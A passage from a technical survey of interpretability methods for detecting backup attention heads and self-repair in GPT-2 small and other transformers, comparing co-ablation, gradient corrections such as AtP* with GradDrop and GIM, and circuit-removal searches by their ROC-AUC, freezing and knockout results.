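| Feeds only A | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking components by their effect in the undamaged model puts the backup third. Ranking them by their effect with A off, which Gong and colleagues call conditional energy, still puts the independent component first. The backup comes first only when components are ranked by how much their effect grows after A is turned off.

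The backup's effect grows when A is removed because the two interact, which means that ablating both does more or less damage than the sum of ablating each alone. If ablating A alone does 0.3 damage, the backup alone 0.2 and both together 1.5, the interaction is 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.0. This equals the growth in the backup's effect, from 0.2 with A intact to 1.2 with A already ablated.

With three name movers in the primary set, a candidate can interact with each of them, each pair and all three, which makes seven interactions. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in the candidate's effect is exactly the sum of all seven, so there is no need to measure each one separately. A backup that responds only when all three name movers are off would have no pairwise interactions, but its effect would still grow. In GPT-2 small, the higher-order interactions matter little, and adding up only the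 pairwise ones recovers the backups almost as well but takes twice as many runs.

### Recovering the eight backups

Gong and colleagues gave the method the three name movers and had it rank the other 141 heads. Its ROC-AUC for the eight documented backups was 0.941. The best gradient method applied to the undamaged model, a corrected one called AtP* with GradDrop, reached 0.665, and single ablation reached 0.603.

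The top of the list is less impressive. Four of the top eight heads are documented backups, and six of the top twenty.

The ranking depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 groups closest to the name movers in the damage their removal causes, the size of the resulting change in the output and their depth in the model. When they used these groups as the primary set, the ROC-AUC averaged about 0.40 on new prompts, which is worse than chance. Adding irrelevant heads to the three name movers also lowered the ROC-AUC, to 0.92 with one such head and 0.74 with four.

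Some of the background growth comes from normalisation. Fixing the normalisation scales at their original values made the backups easier to pick out, raising the ROC-AUC to 0.983. The average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero, but the backups kept 81% of their growth, so rescaling doesn't create the backup signal.

The labels could favour the method, since Wang and colleagues also found the backups by knocking out the name movers. To check this, Gong and colleagues built a second list without knocking out any heads. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the undamaged model. They found five, of which three were documented backups and two, 11.1 and 11.6, were not. On this list, co-ablation had a ROC-AUC of 0.983 and single ablation had 0.444. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* also labels 11.6 a backup, so the original list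 probably missed at least one.

The method also worked with other replacement values, reaching 0.974 with averages and 0.961 with resampled activations. But these replacements came from all positions in the prompts, so they also removed whatever a name mover always writes at the last word. The results therefore don't show whether a backup such as 10.6 responds to the loss of the name or to the loss of that constant output.

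### Good scores for the wrong heads

Recovering labels is an indirect test of whether the chosen heads do the repair. Gong and colleagues therefore took the top eight heads from each method and ran three further tests:

- Freezing: ablate the name movers, hold the chosen heads at their original outputs so that they can't respond, and measure the further loss in logit difference.
- Completion: add the chosen heads to a circuit that lacks backups, and compare what the circuit and the model each lose when the name movers go.
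- Knockout: remove the chosen heads along with the name movers, and see how far the logit difference is from its value when the documented backups are removed instead.

| Chosen by | ROC-AUC | Documented backups in top eight | Loss when frozen | Incompleteness | Distance from backup knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-ablation | 0.941 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Conditional energy | 0.758 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
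| Co-activation | 0.93 | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random choice | about 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

The circuit's incompleteness was 0.47 before any heads were added. Adding the eight heads found by co-ablation lowered it to 0.24, which is better than the published circuit's 0.30. Freezing the documented backups caused a drop of 0.57, and freezing these eight heads caused a larger one.

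Freezing can distinguish the two kinds of redundancy that the growth score mixes. In the proof's OR gate, b's output is the same before and after the removal, so freezing it would change nothing. If a head's output increases only after the removal, freezing it eliminates that increase.

Co-activation ranks heads, without any ablation, by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers from prompt to prompt. It nearly equals co-ablation on the labels, but much of that success comes from depth, since all eight backups are in the last three layers and co-activation tends to favour late heads. Among heads in those layers alone, its ROC-AUC falls to 0.776, while co-ablation's is 0.909.

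Knocking out its heads also gives a result much further from that of knocking out the backups, but freezing them causes the largest loss, 1.97. Copy suppression is a likely reason. If the selection includes a negative name mover, that head keeps pushing against "Mary" at full strength when frozen. Another method in the same study, which ranks heads by the change in what they write directly to the output, often selected head 10.7 and had a freezing loss of 1.62. Gong and colleagues count the distance from the documented backups' knockout against both methods. That is fair for a search for heads that supply the answer, but a search for everything that offsets the loss should find 10.7 too.

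Conditional energy has the opposite problem. It gives the lowest incompleteness in the table, but only one of its eight heads is a documented backup, and freezing them barely hurts performance. These heads matter after the removal mainly because they already mattered before it. Adding them can still lower incompleteness because the test only compares the circuit's total loss with the model's. Any addition that brings the two totals closer looks like an improvement, much as errors of opposite sign made the naive circuit look more faithful than the full one. This version of the test also uses only the removal that produced the rankings, and it ignores any difference between the circuit and the model before that removal.

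Co-ablation's knockout result is weaker than it looks. The logit difference was 2.29 without the name movers and about 1.27 without the documented backups as well. Removing only the name movers would therefore give an average distance from the documented knockout of at least 1.02, compared with 0.99 for co-ablation. The full output distribution supports co-ablation better. Its KL divergence from the documented knockout is 0.17, compared with 0.46 for conditional energy and 0.47 for both co-activation and random heads.

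### Co-activation as a first guess

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, uses co-activation to propose circuits and ablation to test them. The method records how sharply focused each head's attention is on each prompt, groups heads that tend to be focused on the same prompts, and ablates one group. The group passes if ablating it does more damage than ablating random groups of the same size.

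Groups from Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B passed on both artificial and natural text. OLMo's pass on artificial text means little, because the model got only 1% of those prompts right before any ablation. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks, the first grouping attempt found nothing. Grouping prompts by their route through the model then produced a pattern well above chance, but ablating the heads improved the model's predictions. Heads can evidently be active together without forming a circuit that the behaviour depends on.

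In Pythia on natural text, ablating the group lowered the correct token's logit by 52 standard deviations more than ablating random groups did, but raised the loss by only about two standard deviations more. Xu reads this as a sign of redundant later paths. The standard deviations are rough because they come from only five random groups.

A dormant backup would fail this test, since removing it from the undamaged model does no harm. Co-activation can still be useful for finding candidate backups, as its ROC-AUC on the name task suggests, but they have to be tested by ablating them while the primary set is switched off.

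### Which backups respond to the name movers?

Negative interactions can make important heads look minor. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured these interactions for each head of GPT-2 small by replacing its output with the one it produces on a sentence with three unrelated names. Removing name mover 9.9 from a normal run caused a drop of only 0.29, but restoring it in a run on the altered sentence caused a gain of 2.58. The difference, −2.28, is the head's interaction with the rest of the model. The four backups that behave like name movers rank among the top 12 heads by the gain from restoring them, but between 15th and 128th by the drop from removing them.

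To test whether these backups and the name movers stand in for each other, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured each head's effect again.

| Head | Change in its ablation effect once the name movers are off |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 | at most 0.02 either way |
| 11.9 | +0.07 |
| 10.6 | +0.10 |
| 10.2 | +0.26 (from 0.05 to 0.31) |
| 11.2 | +0.60 (from −0.36 to 0.24) |
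| 10.7, a negative name mover | about +1.5 (from −1.25 to 0.27) |

Three of the four backups that resemble name movers hardly change. This is consistent with the wiring, which prevents 9.0 from receiving anything from the name movers, and with the dose experiments, in which 10.1 and 10.10 barely responded. The fourth, 10.2, gains far more, although its interaction with the model as a whole was only −0.07. A head's overall interaction is therefore a poor guide to whether it backs up a particular group.

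The evidence for head 10.6 remains mixed. Its effect grows here without zero ablation, which counts against its takeover being caused purely by zeroing. But a head's ablation effect can grow even if its output stays the same, because later heads that used to offset its loss may no longer do so.

The last two rows of the table also show a weakness in co-ablation, which squares effects and so ignores their direction. Head 10.7's effect shrinks in size from 1.25 to 0.27, so its growth score on these figures would be strongly negative. Head 11.2 would also score slightly below zero, although it switches from opposing the right name to supporting it. The published score uses the whole output distribution and zero ablation, so its exact values will differ, but a method that rewards larger effects will tend to miss components that help by no longer doing harm.

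Interactions also complicate the necessity test. In the same experiments, ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name when it is ablated. The model without its circuit therefore has a lower logit difference than the fully ablated model, though under the necessity test the two should be about equal.

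Compiled models are little help here. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no such interactions in 99 of the 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository, so a method can do well on most of them even if it can't detect conditional effects.

### Correcting the gradients

Gradient methods are much faster than ablating heads one by one, and some now correct for self-repair. AtP* with GradDrop handles effects that cancel. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and a later suppressor subtracts 0.5 in response. The gradient through the whole model is then zero. GradDrop repeats the calculation once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's own computation, and combines the absolute values. When it blocks the suppressor's layer, the head's 0.5 shows up in the result.

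This helps with active heads whose effects later layers hide, but it wouldn't help with the backup in the proof, whose gradient is zero without any cancellation. When Gong and colleagues calculated the same gradient method in both states and took the difference, its ROC-AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.938, almost the same as co-ablation's. Scoring only the damaged model gave 0.779. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing the two states, and the choice between gradients and ablations matters less.

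GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) corrects for a kind of self-repair inside a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that gives half its attention to each of two words carrying the same information. Lowering one word's attention score shifts attention to the other word, and the head's output stays the same. The output changes only when both scores are lowered.

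For attention weights s, the gradient with respect to the score of word j is

sⱼ · Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ), summed over the other words k,

where gₖ is the effect on the output of giving word k more weight. Words with the same effect cancel. If the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the effects are 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first word is 0.49 × 0.02 × 1, or about 0.01, even though the two words together carry nearly everything.

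GIM makes three changes to the gradient calculation:

- It flattens the attention weights, using a softmax temperature of 2. In the example, the third word's weight rises from 0.02 to about 0.09, and the gradient at least doubles.
- It holds the normalisation scale fixed.
- It halves the gradient where two factors depend on the same input. If an input of 3 feeds both factors of (4 × 3) × (5 × 3) = 180, the ordinary gradient estimate for removing the input is 360.

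On MIB, GIM's average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of EAP-IG, but its CMD was about the same. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at telling helpful components from harmful ones, which raises CPR but not CMD as they calculated it. Finding a duplicate path doesn't in itself improve either score. In tests that scored input words instead of circuits, leaving out the attention correction usually made little difference, while leaving out either of the other two hurt performance more. So GIM's results are not evidence that it finds backup heads.

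Edin and colleagues also say that the joint effect of interacting attention scores is the right thing to measure when an earlier change in the model would affect several of them at once. Otherwise, the individual effects should be measured. They acknowledge that GIM naively assumes every change affects all the interacting scores.

Redundant components can also rank highly by gradient. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers with 20 components to sort or reverse lists of numbers. The paper ranked the components by the gradient of the loss with respect to each one's weights and, separately, by the accuracy lost when each was ablated. The two rankings agreed fairly well for reversing (a correlation of 0.72) but poorly for sorting (0.27).

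In the sorting models, ablating the components that gradients most overrated lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points when each was ablated alone and by 43.8 points when they were ablated together. Ye calls this 14 times the predicted damage and concludes that gradients overvalue these "bloats". The ratio exaggerates the effect because it divides the joint loss by the loss from one component. There were about 35 such heads across ten models, an average of three or four per model, so removing that many together would lower accuracy by around 11 points even without redundancy. An output also counted as correct only if the whole list was right, so several small errors could combine into a large loss without any component compensating for another.

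On the first view, single ablation fails more seriously in these models, because the gradients identified components that matter as a group, but ablating them one at a time made them look dispensable.

### Removing the circuit and searching again

Another approach is to remove the circuit and run the discovery method again on what is left. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The models had to tell whether the next noun in a sentence should be a person or a thing. For example, "engineer" fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", while "storm" fits after "The bridge was flooded by the".

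For each model, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit they tested with a faithfulness of at least 85%. These circuits contained from under 2% of the model's connections, in Qwen, to about 13%. They then removed the circuit and searched again. The best new circuit had a faithfulness below 0.0005 in every model. When they removed only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the highest faithfulness was 0.056.

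This is good evidence that no compact second route runs from the input to the answer. Punzo and colleagues point out that it doesn't rule out redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that would show up with other data or another search objective. The second search may also add little to an ordinary necessity test. Ablating the same 20 connections had already reduced faithfulness to between 0.014 and 0.056, so no backup was sustaining the behaviour. A further search could succeed only if the remaining connections were interfering with one another.

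Removing a whole circuit can hide backups for its parts. Like the name movers, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small rely on the S-inhibition heads to steer them away from "John". If researchers removed the entire name circuit, the backups would lose that signal and probably couldn't take over. Removing a whole animacy circuit carries the same risk, because the connection from the input to the first MLP layer ranks near the top in all four models, and any later backup may need it too. Finding backups for the last step requires removing only that step and leaving its inputs working.

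### What the search needs to know

Co-ablation allows this kind of targeted removal, but the researcher has to supply the primary set. This set can be incomplete, since supplying a single name mover was enough for a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Co-ablation is harder to use when nobody has identified the behaviour's main components, as can happen when two redundant paths are both active.

There are also few labels to test against, so Gong and colleagues tested co-ablation without them. They removed one of four groups of heads at a time and used freezing to measure how much each head contributed to the repair. The groups were the name movers and S-inhibition heads on the name task, and the induction and duplicate token heads on sequences of repeated tokens, with three prompt templates for each group. Co-ablation's ranking agreed with these measurements in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation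 was only 0.12.

Gong and colleagues also tried co-ablation on induction heads in eight other models. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen by co-ablation. The total damage was greater than with ten random heads in all eight models, and averaged 6.7 times as much across model families. Choosing the ten heads by AtP* with GradDrop gave an average of 6.9 times, so co-ablation had no clear advantage. A selection can also score well on this test just by doing a lot of damage, whether or not its heads are backups, and Gong and colleagues reject damage as a criterion in their knockout test on GPT-2 small.

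A better test would repeat the search within one circuit. GPT-2 small still has about half its original logit difference after the name movers and the eight documented backups are removed. Researchers could treat those eleven heads as the new primary set, rank the remaining heads by growth, and freeze the top few. If freezing them eliminates the remaining preference for "Mary", the published list of backups is too short. If it changes nothing, whatever preserves the preference was probably active all along.
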